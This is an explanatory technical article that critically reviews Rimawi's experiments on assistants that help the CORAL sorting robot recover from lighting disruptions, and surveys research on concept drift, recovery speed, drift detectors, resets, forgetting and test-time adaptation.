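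The run with the weighted score failed to recover even though the arm handled 76 per cent of the dark cubes. One possible reason is that the ACR in the dissertation depends only on the classifier's confidence. If the assistant makes the arm act on an uncertain cube, the action counts towards autonomy but scores zero in the ACR. The run may also have had to meet a higher threshold than the others, because each run's acceptance threshold is the lowest ACR in its steady phase, and this run had the best steady phase of the four.

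Even without these complications, a single run is weak evidence of how reliable a rule is. A rule that recovers 95 per cent of the time would still fail its only run one time in twenty. The three successes are equally weak evidence, since a rule that usually fails can also succeed once by chance.

Rimawi's steadiness measure compares the number of ACR values below and above the threshold. By this measure, the weighted-score run was steadier than the run with CORAL's own cut-off, even though the weighted score was the only rule that never got the robot back to normal. Rimawi reports both results, but an operator who looked only at steadiness would choose the weighted score.

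### The simulated runs

Rimawi used the simulator to repeat the comparison with two disruptors, a darkness filter and histogram equalisation. He describes 100 runs for each combination of rule and disruptor, or 800 in all. (The dissertation's abstract gives a different figure, more than 800 for each rule.) The table shows the average length of the disrupted state, measured in items.

| Rule | Darkness | Histogram equalisation |
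|---|---|---|
| Own cut-off | 138 | 65 |
| Weighted score | 122 | 65 |
| Two-player game | 118 | 63 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 62 |

Under darkness, all three assistants shortened the disruption, by 16 to 23 items. In a separate experiment on energy use, the robot, CORAL, handled 266 objects in two hours, or one every 27 seconds. At that pace, a 23-item reduction shortens a disruption of roughly an hour by about ten minutes. The three-item difference between the best and worst rules under equalisation is about 80 seconds.

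Rimawi's discussion of these results includes no standard deviations, confidence intervals or significance tests, so we can't tell directly which differences are real. But we can work out how much the runs would have to vary to produce them by chance. With 100 independent runs per rule, a difference in averages is larger than two standard errors only if the standard deviation of the lengths is less than about 3.5 times that difference.

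| Difference between two averages | Standard deviation must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 item | 3.5 items |
| 3 items | 10.6 items |
| 23 items | 81 items |

The 23-item gap under darkness is therefore large enough to trust, but the one-item gap between the game and reinforcement learning under equalisation would be reliable only if the runs were nearly identical in length. Rimawi reports the same ranking of the four rules for both disruptors, but under equalisation two of the rules tie and the other two are almost level with them.

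All four equalisation averages are also just above 60, the protocol's limit for a disruption without recovery. If many runs reached that limit, the averages would look much like this whichever rule was used. But Rimawi apparently didn't enforce the limit under darkness, so this may not be the explanation. A count of the runs that recovered would show whether it is.

### Where the robot and the simulator agree

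The simulations put the four rules in the same order of autonomy under both disruptors: reinforcement learning, the weighted score, the game, and CORAL's own cut-off. The physical runs in the dark gave the same order. Rimawi takes this as support for his findings, and it does suggest that the order isn't an accident of one physical run. But it is weaker evidence that the simulator imitates darkness well, because each rule's formula makes it more or less likely to let the arm act, both on the robot and in the simulator. A rule that always let the arm act would come first in both, even if the simulated darkness looked nothing like real darkness.

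The robot and simulation results disagree most clearly on the weighted score, which never recovered on the robot but in simulation led to shorter disruptions on average than CORAL's own cut-off did. The physical failure may have been bad luck, and an average over 100 simulated runs could easily hide a few failures. The simulator also leaves out some difficulties of the real belt, for example by supplying a perfect teacher. One physical run is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

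The two also agree that reinforcement learning causes the highest emissions, because the agent needs extra computing power. In the physical runs, average emissions per item in the dark were 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for reinforcement learning, 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for the weighted score and 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the game. Rimawi ranks CORAL's own cut-off as the cleanest, but its reported figure of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ is by far the highest. The exponent is probably a misprint, because the cut-off's steady-phase average is exactly ten times that of the other runs, although he describes them as similar.

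These emissions are tiny, and they cover only the computing, not the arm, the belt or the sensors. In the two-hour experiment, the whole system used about 0.6 kilowatt-hours and emitted roughly 7 × 10⁻⁴ kilograms of carbon dioxide per object. If the figures for the rules are also in kilograms, as Rimawi's method implies, switching from the game to reinforcement learning would raise the robot's total emissions by about 2 per cent. The purpose of that experiment was to run all the software on one computer instead of three, which halved the total emissions.

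The two-hour experiment also provides a long run without a disruption, which the comparison of rules lacks. CORAL handled 93 per cent of the objects unaided on the original three computers and 92 per cent on the single one. Both figures are higher than those for any of the steady phases above. CORAL may therefore still have been improving when the lamps went out, in which case the thresholds for recovery were lower than they would have been for a fully trained robot.

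### More autonomy, but how many mistakes?

Rimawi concludes that all three assistants improve on CORAL's own rule, with reinforcement learning the best, followed by the game and then the weighted score. Recovery times in the simulated darkness runs support at least the improvement over CORAL's own rule. The claim about autonomy is true but hard to interpret, because a rule that acts more often raises autonomy whether or not its actions are correct. The results chapter gives no classification accuracy for any rule in any phase.

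CORAL's cut-off makes this a serious gap. The robot asks for help only when the classifier gives the most likely box a probability below 0.38, so an assistant can add autonomous actions only by overruling it on these cubes. If the classifier is well calibrated, its top choice is wrong for more than 62 per cent of them.

In the physical runs, the arm handled 38 more of every 100 dark cubes with reinforcement learning than with CORAL's own cut-off. If the agent overruled a well-calibrated classifier on all 38, at least 23 would probably have gone into the wrong box. This estimate is close to a worst case. CORAL stayed in its recovered state after the agent stopped intervening, so the classifier must have become confident enough to pass the cut-off by itself on many later cubes.

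The classifier may also have been underconfident in the dark. If it correctly classified 80 per cent of the cubes to which it gave a probability of 0.36, overruling it would save a lot of labour and add only a modest number of mistakes, and the agent's first place would be justified. The published figures fit both possibilities.

Confidence that lasts after the assistant has stopped doesn't settle the question either, because the classifier may have learned from its own guesses. In Rimawi and colleagues' paper on CAIS-DMA, the operator decides whether to update the classifier with predictions that the assistant has approved. If the arm puts a dark green cube in the blue box and the classifier then treats "blue" as the correct answer, it will be more confident about the same mistake next time. The ACR would rise and the robot would appear to recover. According to the dissertation, the assistant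 updates the classifier when it carries out an action, but the experiment chapters don't specify whether this includes the arm's guesses or only the person's labels.

Rimawi warns in his introduction that a system which acts on inaccurate predictions wastes operations and makes people correct its work, but none of his four measures counts these corrections. A rule that always let the arm act would have perfect autonomy and no human dependency, even in total darkness, where the arm would misplace about two thirds of the cubes.

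Two further comparisons would show what the assistants contribute. The first would lower the cut-off in CORAL's own rule from 0.38 to 0.35, which would also make the arm act more often but would need no game, learning agent or additional computing. If this did as well as the reinforcement-learning agent, the agent's complexity would be hard to justify. The second would make the arm act on a random selection of the uncertain cubes, with the share fixed so that the arm is as autonomous as it is with the agent. Any advantage the agent had in accuracy or recovery time would then come from choosing the right cubes.

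### The limits Rimawi states

Rimawi calls his rules mainly exploratory and says they need testing beyond CORAL. He expects the results to apply, at most, to laboratory systems of the same type, in which the robot and the person can both perform the same action. He acknowledges that uncontrolled differences between the physical runs could have affected the results. Errors in measuring colour could have too, so he calibrated the camera's white balance and exposure to reduce them.

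He also points out that because the reinforcement-learning agent adds emissions and running times together and rounds the total, it can't distinguish a slow, clean stretch from a fast, dirty one with the same total. He suggests recording the two separately and replacing the table with a neural network, which could handle the resulting larger number of situations. He also proposes testing with very short steady phases and very short disruptions.

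Rimawi's list of limitations mentions neither the single physical run for each rule nor the missing accuracy figures. More physical runs would take a lot of robot time, but the simulated accuracy would be easy to obtain. He has published the software and the pictures, and the simulator needs the correct box for every cube to imitate the person, so anyone who repeated the 800 runs could count how many cubes went in the wrong box under each rule.

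## What determines how fast a model recovers?

How quickly a learning model recovers during a disruption depends mainly on how much its older data still influence it, and also on how many new examples it needs to perform well.

### A single estimate after a sudden change

Suppose a classifier recognises red cubes by their average red level. For the ten-pixel cube in the earlier example, this was 5.2 in full light and 2.4 in the dark. Each time the classifier receives a labelled red cube with red level x, it moves its estimate m a fraction r of the way towards x:

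new m = m + r(x − m).

When the lamps go out, the estimate is 2.8 too high. If every dark cube had a red level of exactly 2.4, each one would remove a fraction r of the remaining gap. After k cubes, the share of the gap still left would be

(1 − r)^k.

With r = 0.1, this share falls below 5 per cent after 29 cubes. With r = 0.02, it takes 149.

A large r has a cost, because real measurements vary and a fast estimate follows the noise too. Let σ² be the variance of the measurements and V the variance of the estimate in the steady phase. Each update keeps 1 − r of the old estimate and adds r times a new measurement, so V = (1 − r)²V + r²σ², which gives

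V = σ² · r/(2 − r).

The steady-phase variance is about 0.053σ² for r = 0.1 and 0.010σ² for r = 0.02. The larger r makes recovery five times faster but the variance five times larger. For small r, the recovery time is about 3/r and the variance is about rσ²/2, so changing r to reduce one increases the other.

The 29 cubes must all be red and labelled. With three equally common colours, 29 red cubes arrive in about 87 items. If the person labels only half of the cubes, the model needs about 174 items. A model that recognises 26 equally common letters would need about 750 items to get 29 examples of a given letter.

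A plain running average gives every item the same weight, however old. After n steady items and k disrupted ones, the remaining share of the gap is n/(n + k), which reaches 5 per cent only when k = 19n. A classifier that had learned from 100 lit red cubes would need 1,900 dark ones, and one that had learned from 1,000 would need 19,000. Long experience makes this kind of learner steadier but slower to adapt, so lengthening the steady phase of a test also lengthens the recovery.

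### Sliding windows

With a sliding window of W items, the gap left by a sudden change shrinks linearly and disappears after W items. The steady-phase variance is σ²/W. The table compares windows with the other estimates at two noise levels.

| Estimate | Items to close 95% of the gap | Steady-phase variance |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 29 | 0.053σ² |
| Window of 19 | 19 | 0.053σ² |
| r = 0.02 | 149 | 0.010σ² |
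| Window of 99 | 95 | 0.010σ² |
| Running average after 100 steady items | 1,900 | 0.010σ² |

At equal noise, the window closes 95 per cent of the gap sooner than the estimate does, because old items drop out of it completely instead of fading. But the window starts more slowly. After five dark cubes, the window of 19 has closed 26 per cent of the gap, while the estimate with r = 0.1 has closed 41 per cent.

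The same trade-off applies to whole models. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) describe small training windows as reactive and large ones as stable. They also point out that moving the end of a window forward brings in new data, while moving the start forward discards old data that may still be useful.

### Detectors and resets

A drift detector lets a model use a long memory while the data is stable and discard it when the data changes. Recovery time is then detection time plus relearning time. *NOMAD* (2025) gives a rough idea of how long each takes in a system that chooses among models of different cost for each item. In one experiment, the system started with wrong estimates of the class proportions. A Page-Hinkley test detected the problem within 150 to 250 items, and the system took another 200 to 500 items to return to its best cost and quality.

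The total grew only with the logarithm of the error in the starting proportions. The single estimate above behaves similarly if recovery means coming within a fixed distance of the new value. With r = 0.1, doubling the initial gap adds about seven items to its recovery.

Detection is faster when the change is larger. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, give the approximate expected delay of a Page-Hinkley test as

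λ / (Δe − δ),

where λ is the alarm threshold, Δe is the jump in the error rate and δ is a small tolerance. With λ = 25 and δ = 0.01, a jump of 50 percentage points takes about 51 items to detect and a jump of 12 points about 227.

This formula assumes that the errors continue until the alarm goes off. Minato and colleagues used such a test to monitor an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that vote on each answer and keep learning. At a threshold of 25, a similar monitor missed 8 per cent of the changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96 per cent of those that raised it by 50. It missed the larger changes because the forest recovered before the evidence reached the threshold.

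Relearning can start before the alarm if the detector has a lower threshold for warnings. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) shows this with a model that detects anomalies. After the data changed, the model's score fell to zero because it classified the new data as anomalies. The system started storing items at the warning and trained a new set of models at the alarm, about ten steps later. After two more updates, performance was close to its old level.

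### When a reset does more harm than good

A reset removes outdated knowledge, but it also removes everything that was still correct. Suppose the average shifts by Δ after n steady items and k disrupted items have since arrived. A running average that keeps all the data has an expected squared error of

(n/(n + k))² · Δ² + σ²/(n + k).

An average of the disrupted items alone has an expected squared error of σ²/k. Resetting is therefore better only if

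Δ² > σ²(1/n + 1/k).

With 100 steady items and 20 disrupted ones, a reset improves the estimate only if the shift is larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation. With only five disrupted items, the threshold is almost half a standard deviation. A small change is therefore worth a reset only if it lasts, and a reset after a false alarm always makes the estimate worse.

Experiments with real learning algorithms agree fairly well with this. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) created 500 streams with each of four standard generators. Every stream had 1,000 items and one sudden change near the middle. They tested three classifiers that learned throughout and were also restarted from scratch whenever one of three detectors raised an alarm. For comparison, they ran the classifiers with perfectly timed restarts and with no restarts.

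Resets clearly reduced the error when the change flipped the labels, but when the change only moved a threshold slightly, even a perfectly timed reset did about as well as no reset. Runs with more false alarms tended to have higher error in 26 of the 36 combinations of generator, classifier and detector, and lower error in two. Runs with later detection tended to have higher error in 23 combinations and lower error in three. These are correlations, so some of the runs with many alarms may have been harder to begin with.

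According to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, some studies found that frequent rebuilding improved accuracy, while others found that it erased useful knowledge. The size of the change may explain this conflict. The duration of the change also matters. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes a change that lasts for a single item. A perfect detector makes the model retrain twice, once when the change starts and once when it ends, which can reduce accuracy more than ignoring the change would.

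A model can also discard only its outdated examples. If the plant manager changes only the box for red cubes, the old examples of green and blue cubes are still correct, and a full reset wastes them. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a decision tree that treats arrival time as an extra feature during training. If time separates the labels in one branch better than any other feature by a set margin, the algorithm removes older examples from that branch when their labels differ significantly from recent ones. The other branches keep their data. On 24 real and partly real streams, this tree performed better than most of the other methods tested.

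### The six-learner comparison

Shaker and Hüllermeier extended their recovery analysis to compare six stream learners. Each test used their mixture stream, with a slow, moderate or sudden change.

Three of the learners did classification. IBLStreams, an instance-based learner, stores examples and predicts from those most similar to the new item. It deletes some of the stored examples when a statistical test detects an abrupt change. The adaptive Hoeffding tree sorts items by testing their features in sequence, and replaces a branch when a detector signals that the branch no longer fits. Evolving fuzzy pattern trees keep alternative trees ready to replace the current one. Shaker and Hüllermeier used them only for tasks with two classes.

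| Stream | Items | Classes | IBLStreams | Adaptive Hoeffding tree | Fuzzy pattern trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 125,000 | 2 | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 2 | Recovered | Recovered after a deep fall | Better after faster changes |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 2 | Recovered after a deep fall | Did not recover | Did not recover |
| Random trees | 125,000 | 5 | Recovered | Recovered more slowly | – |
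| Page blocks | 5,473 | 5 | Recovered | Did not recover | – |
| Letters | 20,000 | 26 | Recovered | Did not recover | – |

The random-tree streams were synthetic and switched between two different sets of rules. The others used real data with reversed or cyclically shifted labels.

IBLStreams recovered in every experiment, including four regression tasks, in which the learner predicts a number. The adaptive Hoeffding tree did well on the long synthetic streams but often failed on the shorter real ones. In the shorter 2013 paper, a plain Hoeffding tree with no special reaction to change also recovered very slowly when the rain labels were reversed.

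Shaker and Hüllermeier suggest that deleting outdated examples is much simpler than rebuilding a complicated tree. The rule for adding a question to a Hoeffding tree shows why rebuilding takes so much data. As Nowak Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026) explain in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, the tree normally adds a question only if it beats the next-best candidate by at least

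ε = √(R² · ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Here n is the number of items that have reached that part of the tree, δ is the accepted risk of error (not the detector's tolerance above) and R is the range of the score used to compare questions. If the score is information gain, R is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes. With δ = 10⁻⁷ and a lead of 0.1, the tree needs about 800 items for two classes and about 17,800 for 26. The letter stream had only 20,000 items.

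This probably explains part of the difficulty with many classes, although a Hoeffding tree can also improve by updating the predictions at its leaves, the ends of its branches. Shaker and Hüllermeier's evidence that more classes slow recovery is suggestive at best. They compare the mushroom and letter data, which differ in much more than the number of classes. With five classes, the tree recovered on a stream of 125,000 items but failed on one of 5,473, so the length of the stream also matters.

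Their explanation has another problem. If every edible mushroom becomes poisonous and every poisonous one becomes edible, the tree's old questions still separate the two groups perfectly, and it only needs to swap the answers in its leaves. But a leaf that has counted 500 edible mushrooms needs more than 500 poisonous ones to change its majority, for the same reason that a running average adapts slowly. Replacing the branch removes the old counts, but it also removes the questions, which are still useful.

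For some learners, recovery also depended on the direction of the change. One regression task was to predict a point's distance from a plane, and a harder version was to predict a cubic function. FLEXFIS, a fuzzy-rule learner, recovered when the task went from hard to easy but not from easy to hard. FIMTDD, a regression tree, recovered smoothly from hard to easy, and IBLStreams recovered in both directions.

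The speed of a change had no consistent effect on recovery. On the five-class synthetic stream, IBLStreams' performance fell further after faster changes. Shaker and Hüllermeier think this is because it deletes stored examples in proportion to its error rate and can delete almost all of them. On the mushroom data, the fuzzy pattern trees recovered better from faster changes, perhaps because their statistical tests detect an obvious change more easily.

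Shaker and Hüllermeier developed IBLStreams, the only instance-based learner they tested. They say they wanted to illustrate recovery analysis, not to prove any method superior. Reversed labels also suit a learner that deletes old examples, because every old example becomes wrong. A milder change, such as dim light, leaves some of them useful.

### What newer comparisons have found

Many newer stream learners combine several trees. In an adaptive random forest, each tree has its own detector. A warning starts training a replacement tree in the background, and an alarm puts it into use. With ten trees, the first alarm tends to come early because any of the detectors can raise it. Minato and colleagues found that after a 33-point jump in error, a forest of ten made its first replacement at least eight times sooner, on average, than a single adaptive tree.

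Yet the replacements seem to contribute little to recovery. Minato and colleagues replayed each change from the same starting point and switched on the forest's mechanisms one at a time. Learning in the existing trees' leaves accounted for 98.6 per cent of the reduction in extra errors, the first replacement for 0.71 per cent and later ones for 0.56 per cent. This suggests that a forest can often recover without rebuilding its trees.

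However, these shares depend on the order of the mechanisms. Leaf learning came first, so its share includes any improvement that either mechanism could have made. In another test with a very severe change, a forest without detectors or replacements ended about 24 points less accurate than the adaptive one. The shares may therefore understate how much replacements matter.

Voting can slow a forest's recovery by giving too much weight to trees that were accurate before the change. Nowak Assis and colleagues found this when a change made different features important. But on most of their synthetic streams, all five tree ensembles returned to similar levels "within a short window" after each change. The streams had a million items, and the researchers averaged their results over 20 points. If the curves use the same points, each point covers 50,000 items, which is too coarse to measure a recovery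 that takes a few thousand.

Recovery speed differed widely on a much shorter stream of 30,000 items. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* compares stream learners with neural networks pretrained on many synthetic tables. These networks make predictions from a memory of recent labelled examples, so they can adapt as the memory changes even though their parameters stay fixed. After the stream's first sudden change, all the networks recovered quickly, while the adaptive Hoeffding tree recovered late. Adaptive random forests and another tree ensemble had not regained even the lowest level on the researchers' scale when the next change came.

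SAM-kNN had not recovered quickly either, although it is instance-based like IBLStreams, so storing examples is not enough for fast recovery. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave a nearest-neighbour method and the pretrained networks the same memory of recent examples and added irrelevant features to the data. These features distorted the nearest-neighbour method's measure of similarity but left the networks largely unaffected. A model that has already learned to use examples needs fewer of them after a change. The evidence on recovery speed comes from one change in one synthetic stream, and the later changes led to easier tasks that were less informative.

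The trade-off between recent and plentiful data also applies to these networks, but it was mild on this stream. One network's accuracy rose from 92.1 per cent with 100 stored examples to 93.8 with 500, then fell slightly to 93.5 with 1,000. *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping recent and uncertain examples and removing redundant ones. In the later comparison, keeping only the latest examples came within 0.3 points of this method on two streams. Keeping the memory up to date could matter much more. Accuracy on a stream of smart-meter data fell from 90.6 per cent to 71.0 when the researchers refreshed the memory only once every 1,000 items.

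Results on real streams show how much the choice of learner matters, although the available figures are average accuracies, not recovery times. The table shows some of Gower-Winter and colleagues' results on two of their 11 streams. The random forest was an ordinary one that they periodically retrained on the latest block of data, without any detector.

| Accuracy (per cent) | Rialto | Insects, abrupt changes |
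|---|---|---|
| Plain Hoeffding tree | 27.3 | 54.9 |
| With resets triggered by the ADWIN detector | 44.5 | 61.3 |
| With a reset every 60 items | 53.9 | 40.0 |
| Random forest retrained on recent data | 80.3 | 69.8 |

Resetting the tree every 60 items nearly doubled its accuracy on one stream but reduced it by 15 points on the other. The retrained forest did better than all the single trees on both streams. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than drift detection, which supports Read and Žliobaitė's complaint that data-stream research overemphasizes accurate drift detection.

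Storing and reprocessing data takes time. The most accurate pretrained network took an average of 167 milliseconds per item on a graphics processor, compared with 6 milliseconds for an adaptive random forest on an ordinary processor. The network would be too slow for some fast streams, but not for CORAL, which handled only about one object every 27 seconds. CORAL is limited more by how many labels the person at the belt can supply.

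## Why can performance fall again when the disruption ends?

If a model has adapted to a disruption, such as darkness, its performance can fall a second time when the disruption ends because its inputs change again. A frozen model does not learn during the disruption, so it returns to its old performance as soon as normal conditions return.

### The size of the second drop

The single estimate used earlier to calculate recovery time also gives the size of the second drop. It tracks the red level of red cubes, which falls from 5.2 to 2.4 when the lamps go out, and each labelled cube closes a fraction r of the gap. After k dark cubes, a share (1 − r)^k of the gap is left. When the light returns, the estimate is therefore wrong by

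1 − (1 − r)^k

of the original shift. The table shows the result for r = 0.1.

| Dark red cubes so far | Estimate | Gap left in the dark | Gap if the light returns now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 35% | 65% |
| 30 | 2.5 | 4% | 96% |

The last two columns always add up to 100 per cent, because a single number can't be right for both conditions. Any improvement in the estimate in the dark makes it worse by the same amount when the light comes back.

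Learning can still be worthwhile if the disruption lasts long enough. To see when, add up the gap over every red cube in the test, in multiples of the original shift. A frozen estimate is wrong by the full shift for each of the k dark cubes and by nothing afterwards, so its total is k. The learning estimate's total is

2 × (1 − (1 − r)^k) / r,

half of it from the dark and half from the recovery phase, if that phase is long enough. With r = 0.1 and 10 dark cubes, learning gives a total of 13 and freezing gives 10. With 30 dark cubes, learning gives 19 and freezing gives 30. The two break even at about 17 cubes, or roughly 1.6/r for other small values of r. This is only a rough guide, since the number of misplaced cubes doesn't rise in exact proportion to the gap.

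A classifier can store more than one number, so it doesn't have to behave like this. CORAL uses a linear classifier, which gives each part of the colour histogram a weight for each box. In the earlier ten-pixel example, a lit red cube had red values from 4 to 6 and a dark one had values of 2 and 3. Training on dark cubes would mostly change the weights for levels 2 and 3, so the classifier might keep everything it had learned about lit ones.

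Performance can fall again when the disruption ends for two likely reasons. The first is that the red values of lit and dark cubes can overlap. A lit green cube may also have some red values of 2, so a classifier that has learned in the dark to associate this level with red cubes could misjudge the green one. The second is regularisation, a part of CORAL's training that discourages large weights. It usually shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so the weights that only lit cubes use would keep shrinking during a long dark phase.

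Rimawi does not separate these causes. He regards a second drop as a clear sign of catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier knowledge caused by new learning. He also thinks CORAL kept some memory of the ordinary pictures, but he infers this from the spread of its carbon emissions in each phase, which is very indirect evidence. A tester could check for forgetting directly by copying the classifier just before the light returns and scoring the copy on a reserved set of lit pictures.

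### CORAL under repeated disruptions

Rimawi also switched the data between disrupted and ordinary several times, and performance fell again after each switch. He reports the fluctuation ratio for four successive states, once with CORAL's own cut-off and once with the reinforcement-learning agent. The table also shows each ratio converted into the share of ACR values below the acceptance threshold.

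| State | Own cut-off: ratio | Share below | Agent: ratio | Share below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 26% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 26% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 62% | 0.17 | 15% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 58% | 0.03 | 3% |

With CORAL's own cut-off, the first return to ordinary data was about as disruptive as the disruption itself. This fits the simple estimate, which, once adapted to the dark, is wrong by almost the full shift when ordinary data returns. The third and fourth states were much worse. Rimawi attributes this to learning different settings, which hampers the classifier's memory.

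Forgetting explains why performance falls at every switch, but not obviously why later falls are worse. In the single-estimate model, the gap at a switch can't exceed the original shift, and recovery takes about as long each time if r is constant.

A shrinking learning rate could account for the difference. CORAL's training software makes smaller updates over time, which makes the classifier steadier but slower to adapt. Suppose the learning rate r starts at 0.1 and halves at every switch, each state provides 60 labelled red cubes, and recovery means reducing the gap to less than 30 per cent of the original shift. Recovery then takes 12 cubes in the first state, 24 in the second and 46 in the third, and the fourth state ends before the estimate recovers. If r stays at 0.1, recovery takes 12 cubes in every state.

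Both causes may therefore contribute, but this is an interpretation that Rimawi did not test. The learning rate would have to fall steeply to have this effect, since a rate that halved only once every thousand labels would make little difference in a test of a few hundred cubes. The figures also jump between the second and third states rather than rising steadily, and the agent's ratio peaks in the third state too, so something about that state may have made it harder. Rimawi gives one ratio per state and no measure of spread, so chance is another possible explanation. Repeating the experiment with a constant learning rate would help to identify the cause. If the later ratios stayed near 0.35, the shrinking rate would be the likely cause.

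The agent reduced the ratio in every state, by a factor of about 7 to 47. The agent was available after each switch because Rimawi treats the return of ordinary conditions as another disruption. In his earlier physical run, the agent stopped before the lamps came back on, and CORAL never became steady again. The low ratios show that CORAL remained autonomous, but accuracy figures would be needed to show that the classifier could still sort lit cubes correctly.

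### Whether to learn during the disruption

The operator of CAIS-DMA can let the classifier learn from its own guesses or discard them. Rimawi and colleagues expect that discarding the guesses will make a second drop less likely but keep the robot dependent on the assistant for longer.

Discarding the guesses would not remove the second drop completely, because the classifier also learns whenever the person sorts a dark cube. To remove it completely, the operator would have to discard the person's labels too. CORAL would then keep referring dark cubes to the person at the same rate until someone repaired the lamp.

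The break-even point indicates roughly how long a failure must last before learning is worthwhile. At CORAL's pace of one object every 27 seconds, a 20-minute failure would affect about 44 cubes, 15 of them red if the colours were equally common. Even if the person labelled every cube, this would be just short of the 17 needed to break even with r = 0.1. During a two-hour failure, the robot would receive almost 90 red cubes, and learning would clearly be worthwhile.

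### How errors reinforce themselves without labels

In test-time adaptation, the model has no labels, so it can train on its own mistakes during the disruption. This can make what it learns less reliable than what an online learner learns from correct labels.

Many of these methods reduce entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Raising "blue" to 0.9 reduces it to 0.47 bits. The update therefore favours whichever class is already more probable, even if the cube is actually green. The model is then more likely to classify the next green cube as blue, which strengthens the error again.

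A similar thing happens when a method treats the model's predictions as labels (pseudo-labels) and uses them to rearrange the model's internal representation of the data. Wang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Clean Data*, describe how these methods pull together items with the same pseudo-label and push apart items with different ones. Wrong pseudo-labels can therefore separate items from the same class and group items from different classes, which makes further wrong pseudo-labels more likely.

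Wang and colleagues tested how well adaptation withstands contaminated data, using models that classify time series such as movements recorded by a wearable sensor. They first trained each model on one source of data, such as one person, and then let it adapt to another. They mixed the new data with one of five kinds of contamination:

- items that an attacker designed to mislead the model
- items from a different but fairly similar source
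- items from a very different source
- artificial noise
- distorted versions of the new data, with ten types of distortion at five severities

The model adapted to a mixture of clean and contaminated items but was scored only on the clean ones. A poor score therefore reflects the lasting effect of learning from contaminated items, not the difficulty of classifying them. The same kind of damage can cause a second drop after a disruption ends, although here the clean and contaminated items arrive together.

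Existing methods varied widely in stability. Wang and colleagues' method pulls together items that already look similar, rather than using pseudo-labels to decide which items belong together. It weights each item by the model's confidence and uses a weak repulsion to stop all the items from merging. On two datasets, adding it to an existing method, ACCUP, gave the best average and worst-case performance of the methods they compared. Their formula gives an item with no uncertainty about 12 times the weight of one with maximum uncertainty. This limits the influence of uncertain items, but an item that the model misclassifies with high confidence still gets almost full weight.

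### How much ordinary performance is lost

*AcTTA* measures the second drop more directly in an experiment on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and image compression. Several methods adapted to the corruptions one after another without a reset. After each corruption, the researchers measured the error on uncorrupted photographs.

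| Error (per cent) | Corrupted photographs, average | Ordinary photographs, after 1 corruption | Ordinary photographs, after 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.8 | – | – |
| Batch normalisation only | 39.6 | 27.7 | 27.5 |
| Tent | 40.9 | 26.7 | 48.4 |
| CoTTA | 38.2 | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| AcTTA | 34.9 | 28.4 | 28.3 |

Tent, which adjusts a small set of parameters to reduce entropy, almost doubled its error on ordinary photographs. It also lost its advantage on corrupted ones. Its error on the first corruption was 40 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the unadapted model, but on the last its error was 57 per cent, compared with the unadapted model's 42 per cent.

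The batch normalisation method only rescales the model's internal signals to suit the current batch, and carries nothing over to the next. Like a frozen model, it therefore has no earlier adaptation to undo, and its error on ordinary photographs hardly changed. It also did slightly better than Tent on corrupted photographs overall. A method without memory can therefore cope with a temporary change if each batch contains enough information to adapt to.

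CoTTA repeatedly resets a random selection of its parameters to their original values. Its error on ordinary photographs didn't grow, but after the first corruption it was already about seven points higher than batch normalisation's. A tester who looked only at the change over time would miss this gap.

AcTTA adjusts the activation functions, which determine how strongly each unit in the network responds to its input. It shifts the point where the response begins and changes the slopes on either side. AcTTA argues that this protects what the model learned before, because the other weights stay fixed. That can't be the whole explanation, since Tent leaves most of the weights fixed too. Smaller updates are probably not the reason either, because AcTTA typically uses a learning rate about ten times that of earlier methods.

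### When old conditions return

Disruptions such as lamp failures and fog can recur. A model could improve each time a condition returns, but its errors also have more time to accumulate.

If errors accumulate for long enough, the model may collapse and give almost every input one of a few classes. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use the concentration of the model's predictions as a warning sign. They average its raw scores over a batch, convert the average into a probability p for each class, and calculate

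C = Σ p log p.

With three classes, C is −1.10 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one class has all the probability. When C rises above its own moving average, the software restores part of the network to its original parameters. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where the effects of wrong labels tend to appear first, and restores more layers the further C is above the average. A penalty also pulls parameters that were important under earlier conditions back towards their previous values.

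Lim and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using four corruptions so severe that the unadapted model classified only 3 per cent of the images correctly on average. They repeated the sequence of corruptions 20 times. The base method was ROID, which continually blends the adapted parameters with the original ones.

| Accuracy (per cent) | First visit | Twentieth visit |
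|---|---|---|
| ROID | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| With full resets at fixed intervals (RDumb) | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| With several specialised models (ReservoirTTA) | 31.5 | 37.1 |
| With selective resets | 35.7 | 43.0 |

With full resets the model hardly improved, because it repeatedly discarded what it had learned. With selective resets it gained seven points.

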